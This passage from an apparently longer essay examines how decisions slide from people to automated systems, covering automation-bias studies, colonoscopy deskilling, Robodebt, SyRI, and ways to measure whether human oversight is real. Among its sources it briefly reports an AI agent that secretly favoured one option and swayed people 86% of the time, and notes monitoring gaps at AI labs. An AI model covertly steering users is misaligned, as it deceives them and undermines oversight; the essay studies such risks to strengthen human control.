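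Professionals make the same mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

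Other studies have found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that did not find it. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit this pattern, though no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

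The mammogram experiment also doesn't show what the radiologists would have answered without advice. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a stricter method that counts only cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to a wrong suggestion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applied a similar test to members of the public and a sample from the US military academy at West Point. Participants identified something, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

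Evidence from real consultations is even more reassuring. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. Training may also protect people. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among the more advanced residents, though the sample was too small to establish the size of the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable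 for the result.

Even a strong bias may be worth accepting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what the professionals achieved alone. Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases alone, in 90% when a program gives correct advice and in 40% when it gives wrong advice. If the program is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the doctor who uses it is right in

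0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*.

A doctor who uses the program is right more than 75% of the time when *p*, the program's accuracy, is above 0.7, so a program that is right 75% of the time helps the doctor despite the bias. Once *p* is above 0.8, however, the program does better alone than the doctor does with it. If the program is right 95% of the time, the doctor who uses it is right only 87.5% of the time, and a manager can fairly say that the doctor is adding mistakes.

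This is a powerful argument for taking the last step from advice to decision, but it depends partly on the doctor's bias. A doctor who could tell when to distrust the program would improve on it, like the pilot in Kuflik's example who sees the mountain ahead. The manager should therefore find out whether better training or a different screen would help before concluding that the doctor is useless.

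### Losing the ability to check

Doctors can catch a program's mistakes only if they can still do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to the tool.

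The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without the tool, or 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

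Once the tool was in use, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. A clinic that looked only at these figures would keep the tool, overlooking the 28.4% its doctors had achieved before they ever used one. After adjustment, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could have been due to chance. If the drop in unaided performance is real, part of the clinic's need for the tool comes from having used it, and a clinic that gave it up would do worse, at least at first, than if it had never started.

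But something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The proportions of men and women, and of patients who were sedated, also differed before and after. The researchers adjusted for the factors that seemed to matter, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects other differences remained. The drop was largest at the clinics with the best earlier figures, as one would expect if those figures had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

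Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for 28 years on average. A change in attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such a tool. If attention is the cause, the doctors may recover as quickly as they declined, which would make the problem easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

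The case for the tool is still considerable. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the real gain may be smaller, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without AI. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

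In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to morality. She argued that moral skills, such as knowing when a rule needs an exception, come from practice, so a technology that takes over the practice may leave people without the skill. For example, robots that look after the old and sick might relieve people of the work through which they learn to care for others. Vallor also thought that well-designed technology could give people more moral practice. Susienka's prediction about judges who stop asking whether sentences are just is an instance of moral deskilling. Both predictions are plausible but much harder to test than a claim about colonoscopies, because there is no agreed count of how often a judge overlooks a reason for mercy.

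### Better machines and faster rivals

A machine can also earn greater authority. Over a weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its AI research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Few people would object to a researcher handing over work that an agent does well. But as agents improve, checking their work becomes less worthwhile. Suppose each result takes half an hour to check. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time, checking 100 results takes 50 hours and finds 50 failures, or one an hour. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the same 50 hours of checking finds five failures, or one every ten hours. A sensible manager may decide to spend the time on something else, and will be right unless one of those five failures is very damaging.

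Competition can push managers to stop checking a program's work even when the checks are worthwhile. Suppose a person reviews a contract for $100. A program does it for $5, and a person can check the program's work for another $60. In two contracts out of a hundred, the program misses a clause that the check would have caught. Each miss costs somebody $10,000, an average of $200 per contract reviewed. If the reviewing firm has to pay for its mistakes, an unchecked review costs it $205 and a checked one $65, so it uses the program and keeps the check. If the client bears the loss, an unchecked review costs the firm only $5, and firms that approve the program's work without checking it can undercut those that check.

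Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes tasks in critical fields, rigorously monitoring a machine can cost so much that a person is the better value. People keep this advantage only as long as somebody insists on the monitoring.

Even people leading AI development may want it to slow down. Kahn reports that when OpenAI published its account, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals can carry on.

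In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes able to do more of this work at lower cost, each firm and each government has a reason to replace people with it.
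3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them, and strikes, boycotts and votes lose much of their force.
4. The changes reinforce one another. For example, firms that earn their money through AI can use it to lobby for laws that favour more AI.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even though no AI system ever seized power and every step made sense to whoever took it.

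Oil-funded states show how the third step might work. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on taxing its citizens, and often listens to them less. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison suggests that dependence on citizens is one of several supports for good government, and that strong institutions may survive without it.

Critics can also argue that people may keep their influence by owning the machines. A pensioner with shares and a vote does no work, yet companies and politicians still take notice of her. This argument applies more to people who own shares than to those who don't, and it assumes that governments will keep protecting the property of people they no longer need.

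Another reply is that if AI systems do what their users want, everyone will have a capable adviser that can warn them about the slide and help them organise against it. This may be the best hope, but good advice to each user isn't necessarily good for everyone. An honest adviser might tell each of ten competing firms, correctly, that it will go bankrupt unless it replaces its staff. To avoid this, the firms would need an agreement or a law that binds them all. Societies have managed this before, for example by banning child labour, so competition makes the slide more likely but not inevitable.

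Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose something essential even if AI always acted in their interests. As machines became better than people at making decisions, he argues, people would have less and less reason to make their own and would lose the skills to do so. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can no longer make them well. His argument assumes that no benefit could make up for the loss of autonomy. This assumption is too strong if it covers every loss, since it would rule out even Moor's cars that passengers cannot override. His prediction that institutions would start to resist human decisions is more worrying, because people could then no longer take back the authority they had delegated.

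### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no competitors, and its method was simple enough to carry out with a pocket calculator. The scheme grew mainly through function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond those it was approved for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines this more exactly as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in what a data-processing system properly does. The system seems to be doing a little more of the same thing when it has begun to do something else.

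Australians on welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared these reports with employers' figures from the tax office. A mismatch only suggested that something might be wrong. Officials picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, and a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

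In late 2014 the department's staff designed a cheaper process. The tax office usually had only a total for the year or for a period of employment, so the new system would divide that total evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a cook earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The tax office's total is $26,000, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. It then counts $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and calculates that she owes money.

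The data were the same as before, but they had a new function:

| Stage | What the data match did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Picked out mismatches for possible review | Investigated about 20,000 cases a year |
| 2015 pilots | Supplied the amount of a debt if the person didn't respond | Ran the process by hand |
| From September 2016 | Produced about 20,000 notices a week and calculated debts automatically | Very little in most cases |

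Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A memo to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging, and stated that no new law was needed and that officials would assess income the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. The change was imperceptible, as Koops's definition requires, partly because officials hid it.

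The government expected the scheme and the other welfare measures in its package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It started with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and later extended the scheme to five more. The overview by the royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that early results had little effect on the government's plans. Only about 40% of the people contacted in the 2015 pilots got in touch. Many of the others had moved or no longer checked their government accounts, but under the new rules they could end up with a debt for not responding. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

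On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is close to level 6, at which a system acts unless a person objects in time. But the person who had to object was the one who would have to pay, not a trained operator. That person might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website advised keeping them for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By January 27, 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts calculated by averaging. The system could also add a 10% penalty. AIhub (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

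By the end of 2016, newspapers had published many reports about people being asked to repay debts they plainly didn't owe, and one report concerned a young man's suicide. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. In April he reported that the system's rules reflected the law. The department restarted the system, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

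Members of an administrative tribunal kept ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual cases but kept using averaging, and few people noticed the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish them. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version.

Two people then took their debts to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the proceedings. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, who advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The second case ended with the court declaring the same, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

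According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Commonwealth unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid roughly A$751 million. The royal commission gives slightly lower totals, with A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The court approved a settlement of A$112 million and, in June 2026, a further A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

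Officials who averaged by hand would also have broken the law, and the 2015 pilots did roughly this, so one could see Robodebt as a failure of government rather than of delegation. But at 20,000 reviews a year, officials would have taken more than 40 years to work through the original mismatches, and they would have heard from many puzzled people on the way. Automation let the department repeat its mistake 20,000 times a week while hardly speaking to anyone. The case doesn't count against using computers in welfare, since the older data match had helped officials find real overpayments for years.

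An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that treating function creep as an exception is misleading, because the possibility of adding new functions is a core feature of such systems. If so, a parliament that approves a data match for one purpose should expect proposals to use it for others. Robodebt's designers didn't have to collect any new kind of data because the match already existed. That made the next step cheaper, as the plain cameras did in Volokh's example.

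### Where the growth stopped

Some institutions have stopped much earlier. Zhou's endoscopy unit in California tried an AI tool for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the tool and 41.8% without it, so the unit stopped using it, though it may reconsider. The decision was easy because the unit had a clear measure of success and recent figures from doctors working alone, and it had not promised anyone savings. The Australian government, by contrast, had put Robodebt's savings in its budget before the pilots were over.

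A Dutch court stopped a much larger system. A 2014 law let public bodies combine data on people's work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing in a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). A secret model then flagged people for officials to investigate for fraud, and cities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Several civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

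The state argued that SyRI only produced a signal and that people decided what to do about it. The court replied that a signal could still significantly affect someone's private life. (The EU's highest court later reasoned similarly about credit scores in the SCHUFA case.) The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that it would not disclose how the model worked, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check whether the model was accurate or discriminated against the poor.

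Secrecy therefore had opposite effects in the two countries. In Australia it protected the scheme, because people could hardly challenge a debt when the notice didn't explain how it was calculated. In The Hague, secrecy made it harder for the state to justify its interference with private life, as it was required to do. The Dutch plaintiffs could also challenge the whole law. Australians at first had to contest their debts one at a time, so the department could cancel a troublesome debt and keep the system. It could no longer do this once a class action covered hundreds of thousands of people.

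Control of the information also mattered. The Ombudsman depended largely on what the two departments told him, and could only recommend changes. The Solicitor-General worked out the law for himself, and the court could make a binding declaration. Publicity peaked in early 2017, nearly three years before the scheme ended, so public anger was not enough to stop it.

A reversal may not last, and it isn't always an improvement. Flint, for example, gave up a program for finding defective water pipes. The Dutch parliament has since passed a law on data-sharing partnerships that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". In Australia, the minister for government services announced thousands of new public service jobs, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had also recommended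 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published algorithms, and a body to audit them.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that the government still hasn't acted on the recommendations about automation. It describes a current scheme in which people can appeal against a computer's assessment, but the reviewer can only order a new assessment, which the computer again decides.

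## How can a harmful series of steps be recognised in time?

Robodebt ended nearly three years after newspapers had shown what was wrong with it. The Polish clinics could see their doctors' unaided performance drop only because they had figures from before the tool arrived. To notice a harmful series of steps while it is still cheap to stop, people can make four checks before each step:

1. Describe the whole path, and ask whether people would accept its end if someone proposed it all at once.
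2. Compare the new arrangement with a fixed baseline, not with the step before.
3. Measure who really decides.
4. Find out whether anyone could undo the step.

An invented example shows how the checks work. Each year, a benefits office decides 10,000 claims for help with rent. A program recommends a decision on each, and 4% of its recommendations, or 400 a year, are wrong. An officer must review every recommendation before it takes effect.

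### Describe where the path ends

Suppose the managers want to let officers approve routine cases with a single click. To check the whole path, they would write down the steps that might plausibly follow. Officers might approve more and more kinds of claim this way. Later, recommendations might take effect unless an officer objects within a day, and the office might stop training people to assess claims by hand. The managers would then describe the result as one proposal, in which a program decides who gets help with rent and nobody in the office can tell whether its decisions are right. If the claimants and officers who would have to live with this would refuse it, the managers have reason to look closely at one-click approval.

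In Volokh's example of street cameras, voters would have rejected the full system in a single vote but accepted it in two steps. The check can reveal this, but it can also mislead, because some of the voters who would have rejected the full system wanted it and objected only to its price. So it matters why people would reject the final result, as well as whether they would.

Companies that develop AI are on a path of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the whole path. AI agents first do the research work, then review one another's work, and finally choose what to research and approve major steps such as releasing a model. The path ends when people no longer direct, carry out, review or authorise any of this work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's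 AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though no measured part of the work was fully autonomous. The company has a reason to go further, since Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

Someone who hears only about the next step will probably weigh it against this waiting time. A description of where the series ends lets them also ask whether a company should build ever more capable systems with nobody in charge of the process. Averages can hide how near that end is, because AI could lead every task in one line of research while the average is only 26%. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to flag such lines separately.

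This check depends on a forecast, which may be wrong. Few Australians who approved of the old data match would have guessed that it would one day be used to calculate debts. People may also predict an outcome correctly but judge it badly, like the preacher who opposed freeing slaves because black people might become governors. A refusal is therefore a good reason to make the other checks, but on its own it is a weak reason to stop.

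### Keep the baseline where it is

Managers usually compare a change with the arrangement it replaces. Suppose the office accepts any change that makes the program's error rate at most 5% worse than it was just before, for example 4.2% instead of 4%. After ten such changes, the error rate may have grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

The error rate would then be 63% higher than at the start, and the program would make about 650 mistakes a year instead of 400, although nobody approved a loss of more than 5% in any single change. If the office compared every change with the original error rate of 4%, the same tolerance would never allow more than 420 mistakes a year.

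If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug that barely works. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software that its makers keep updating. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and alerts a specialist. When US regulators approved it, it detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one. Under the rule that Feng and colleagues consider, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one such figure and worsens none by more than a set margin. If the margin is two percentage points and regulators compare each update only with the version before it, five updates could lower the share of blockages found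 from 87% to 77%, as long as each one correctly cleared slightly more of the scans without a blockage.

Comparing every update with the first approved version limits how far accuracy can fall below the original level, but a program that had improved from 87% to 95% could slip back to 85% and still pass. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad update will pass. If each test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, and the maker submits 20 bad updates, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon found that simple approval rules regularly let accuracy decline. Rules that controlled the rate of bad approvals curbed the decline and blocked few useful updates.

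A baseline must eventually be replaced, because the law and the people who claim both change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "bridge test", which compares each new baseline with the old one on the same measure and adds the permitted loss to a running total. Without this test, the office would lose track of earlier losses each time it replaced the baseline. If it made three replacements and allowed a loss of half a percentage point each time, the running total would show that they could have hidden a loss of up to 1.5 points.

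The office has to record its baseline before the first step, because it may not be able to reconstruct one later. It will also notice declines only in the things it measures. If it tracked only its error rate, for example, it would not see that claimants could no longer reach anyone by telephone.

### Measure who really decides

A few years later, the managers raise each officer's daily target from 40 cases to 240. The time spent on each case falls from 12 minutes to two, and the share of the program's mistakes that officers catch falls from 80% to 20%, so 320 of the 400 mistakes get through instead of 80. The written rules still require an officer to review every decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that declaring human oversight does not prove that it exists.

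The time officers spend on each case is the easiest thing to measure, and a drop from 12 minutes to two should worry anyone. But it isn't conclusive, because a better screen might also let officers work faster. The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is even more ambiguous. The last column of this table shows what would happen if the program improved and officers still reviewed carefully:

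| | Careful review | Hurried review | Better program, careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's mistakes | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Mistakes officers catch | 320 | 80 | 80 |
| Mistakes that get through | 80 | 320 | 20 |
| Override rate | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The override rate falls to 0.8% whether officers stop looking or the program makes a quarter as many mistakes. Managers who see only this figure may think the program has improved while 320 wrong decisions go out. They should not set a target for overrides either, since officers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations. Rejecting 1% of the 9,600 correct ones would add 96 mistakes to the 80 that careful review lets through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

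The office can tell the two situations apart by planting errors. It would slip 100 invented claims, each with a wrong recommendation, in among the real ones and count how many the officers correct. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. They want AI companies to test their staff similarly, with flawed code and flawed proposals for major decisions. In a trial they cite, people whose AI agent secretly favoured one option chose that option 86% of the time.

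Reviewers can misjudge how well they are doing, so asking them is not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are, since they may be easier to spot than real ones and reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests measuring this effect by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the machine and its reviewers fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. To find the machine's own errors, the office could take 500 approved decisions at random and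 ask someone to decide them afresh without seeing the program's answers. In the example, this person should find about four mistakes if the original review was careful and about 16 if it was hurried. If officers missed 20% of planted errors but 60% of the program's own, the ratio would be 3, and a test using only planted errors would have given false reassurance.

The office can also learn from when each mistake is discovered. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether people discover a defect during review, between review and use, or only in use. If review catches fewer of the office's mistakes and appeals reveal more, the review has probably weakened. A low number of appeals proves little, though, because claimants may not know how to appeal or may be afraid to.

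Reviewers can also be too slow or too few. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring program flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people read about 50. At that rate, staff would need almost two years to read 5,000 flags from a single serious incident, though they could presumably speed up in an emergency. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and argue that organisations need to work out how many agents one person can oversee reliably.

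### When less checking is right

The managers may still have been right to raise the target. Hurried review saves 100,000 minutes a year but lets 240 more mistakes through, a saving of about 417 minutes, or seven hours, for each extra mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost. The new target is an improvement if a mistake takes less than seven hours to put right, counting the claimant's time as well as the office's, but not if mistakes lead to families losing their homes.

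Lijo also works out when it makes sense to stop checking altogether. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error once someone has found it, and *c* the minutes an undetected error costs later. On fairly simple assumptions, checking pays only if the machine's error rate is above

κ / (*c* − *R*).

If κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A machine that errs less often than this should work unchecked, because checking it wastes time. But to be 95% confident that it errs so rarely, its owners would need to audit 352 pieces of its work without finding an error.

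People who trust a machine too much stop checking before they have this evidence, and they work faster as a result. Lijo tested this by having one AI system review another's drafts, each containing nine figures. When the reviewer's estimate of the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. It let none through when its estimate was correct. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an office that measured only speed would have preferred the less accurate reviewer.

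If a test shows that reviewers have stopped catching errors, their working conditions may be the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what reviewers need, including training on cases known to be wrong, information about the system's limits and an assurance that overriding the system won't harm their careers, which an officer with a target of 240 cases a day doesn't have.

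### Does the system answer to human reasons?

The test of meaningful human control addresses what counts as a mistake and who has to answer for it, which a catch rate doesn't settle. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one, based on philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail to respond to reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that belong to someone else. The paper turns these two requirements into conditions on a whole system, including its machines, its users and the rules they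 follow.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons bear. A system can give the right answers without meeting this condition. In one example, a program seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To test for tracking, one can change a relevant fact to see whether the answer changes, then change an irrelevant one to see whether it stays the same. Robodebt would have failed this test because moving earnings from one fortnight to another did not change its average.

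The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier of the rent program knows that it handles self-employed claimants badly but assumes that the office will answer for the decisions. The head of the office accepts that responsibility but believes the program works for everyone. Then nobody meets the condition, even though someone has signed every decision.

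On this account, having a person at the controls is not enough for meaningful control, and is not always necessary. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. A machine that acts alone may be under control if people have understood it and confined it to suitable conditions, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still controls it, and a minister who wanted to refuse as many valid claims as possible could have the same control over a benefits program.

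Kozlovski (2025) objects in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons often fail to single out one choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either, because then it would be sensible to toss a coin. Similarly, an officer whose unpaid soldiers have mutinied has good reasons both to negotiate and to punish, and no amount of computing power would reveal a single best response.

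These cases make tracking difficult because a program that calculates an answer needs numerical weights for the reasons, and those weights require a common unit that may not exist. They make tracing difficult because the person responsible may be unable to explain the result. If a program recommends giving an organ to patient A, a doctor who learns that A is younger still doesn't know why A should have it rather than B, who has other things in her favour. Kozlovski adds that a doctor who sees good reasons on both sides may stop contesting the program's advice. Designers could make programs withhold a recommendation in such cases, but the programs would be of little use if the cases are common.

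The objection is weaker when the test serves as a warning. Kozlovski accepts that explanations may still be good enough to rule out plainly bad reasons, which is what an office watching for a slide needs most. But borderline cases can also contribute to a slide. Twenty officers judging whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment will not all agree. If a program instead applies one set of weights to all these cases, the office in effect adopts a policy that nobody chose. The office can detect this by comparing the results of such cases before and after the change.

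Others doubt that the conditions are clear enough to apply. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent account of which conditions are essential, although many of the works it covered mention tracing or tracking. In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) considers it highly improbable that designers can identify every relevant reason in advance. An office can avoid part of this difficulty by testing for particular failures, because it can discover that its program ignores a relevant reason without having a complete list of them.

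### Could anyone undo it?

The managers could switch the program off tomorrow, but after some years of reviewing 240 cases a day, few officers may still know how to assess a claim from the beginning. The office could test this by having officers decide 200 randomly chosen claims a year by hand. If each claim takes an hour, this would take up 200 of the roughly 1,670 hours that hurried review saves. It would also keep the officers in practice and give the office new figures to compare with the baseline.

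The British writer David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Kuilman compares the process to a snowball that grows as it rolls, and gives cars as an example. Once most people drive, towns need fewer roadside inns and nearby villages, governments build institutions around driving, and people come to regard cars as a fact of life rather than something to debate.

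The dilemma describes a tendency, and societies sometimes overcome it. Countries took lead out of petrol, but only after decades of use had harmed a great many children. Collingridge concluded that people who can't foresee harms should prefer arrangements that are easy to correct. The office might start by giving the program a tenth of its claims, keep its records in a form that other programs can read, and sign a contract it can end at short notice. Kuilman similarly suggests limiting the number of users so that a technology doesn't become entrenched. If the program is better than the officers, however, nine-tenths of claimants have to wait for the improvement.

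### Precaution and false alarms

The precautionary principle is meant for the early stage, when the harm is still uncertain. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". In the benefits office, this would justify keeping careful review for decisions that could lead to someone losing their home, even if no one had yet shown that hurried review leads to evictions. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, so the managers would have to show that the single click was safe before introducing it.

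The principle therefore allows action before the evidence is complete, which the dilemma seems to require. The drawback is that some of the harms it guards against would never have happened. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version, taken literally, forbids every option, because refusing a technology has risks too. If officers take six weeks over a claim that the program could settle in two days, some tenants will lose their flats while they wait. A clinic that refused the polyp-marking tool because of the Polish results would give up the higher detection rates seen in the randomised trials.

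False alarms will be common even if the checks are fairly good, because most changes are harmless. Suppose an agency considers 100 changes, five of which would begin a harmful slide, and its checks flag 80% of the harmful changes and 20% of the harmless ones. They will flag four of the five harmful changes and 19 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged change is then better than approving them all only if the average harmful slide does more than 4.75 times as much damage as the average harmless change does good. A slide that ends in hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts easily passes that threshold, but one that ends in slightly worse sorting of the office's mail probably doesn't.

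An alarm should usually lead to a less drastic response than refusal, such as a trial on a tenth of the claims that includes planted errors and ends on a set date unless someone renews it. The end date makes managers justify continuing, rather than leaving critics to argue for stopping. A trial is much less useful where the first serious mistake would be irreversible, because the trial itself could cause it. In those cases, people have to decide beforehand whether to accept the risk or rule the step out.

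## What makes a red line hold?

A step that people rule out in advance may still tempt whoever has to keep to the rule later. Whether the rule holds depends partly on how its authors wrote it. Suppose the managers of the benefits office decide that their program may recommend refusing a claim for help with rent but must never settle the matter. They could restrict what the program is able to do, how the office uses it, or what may result from it:

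| Limit on | The office's rule | When someone can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
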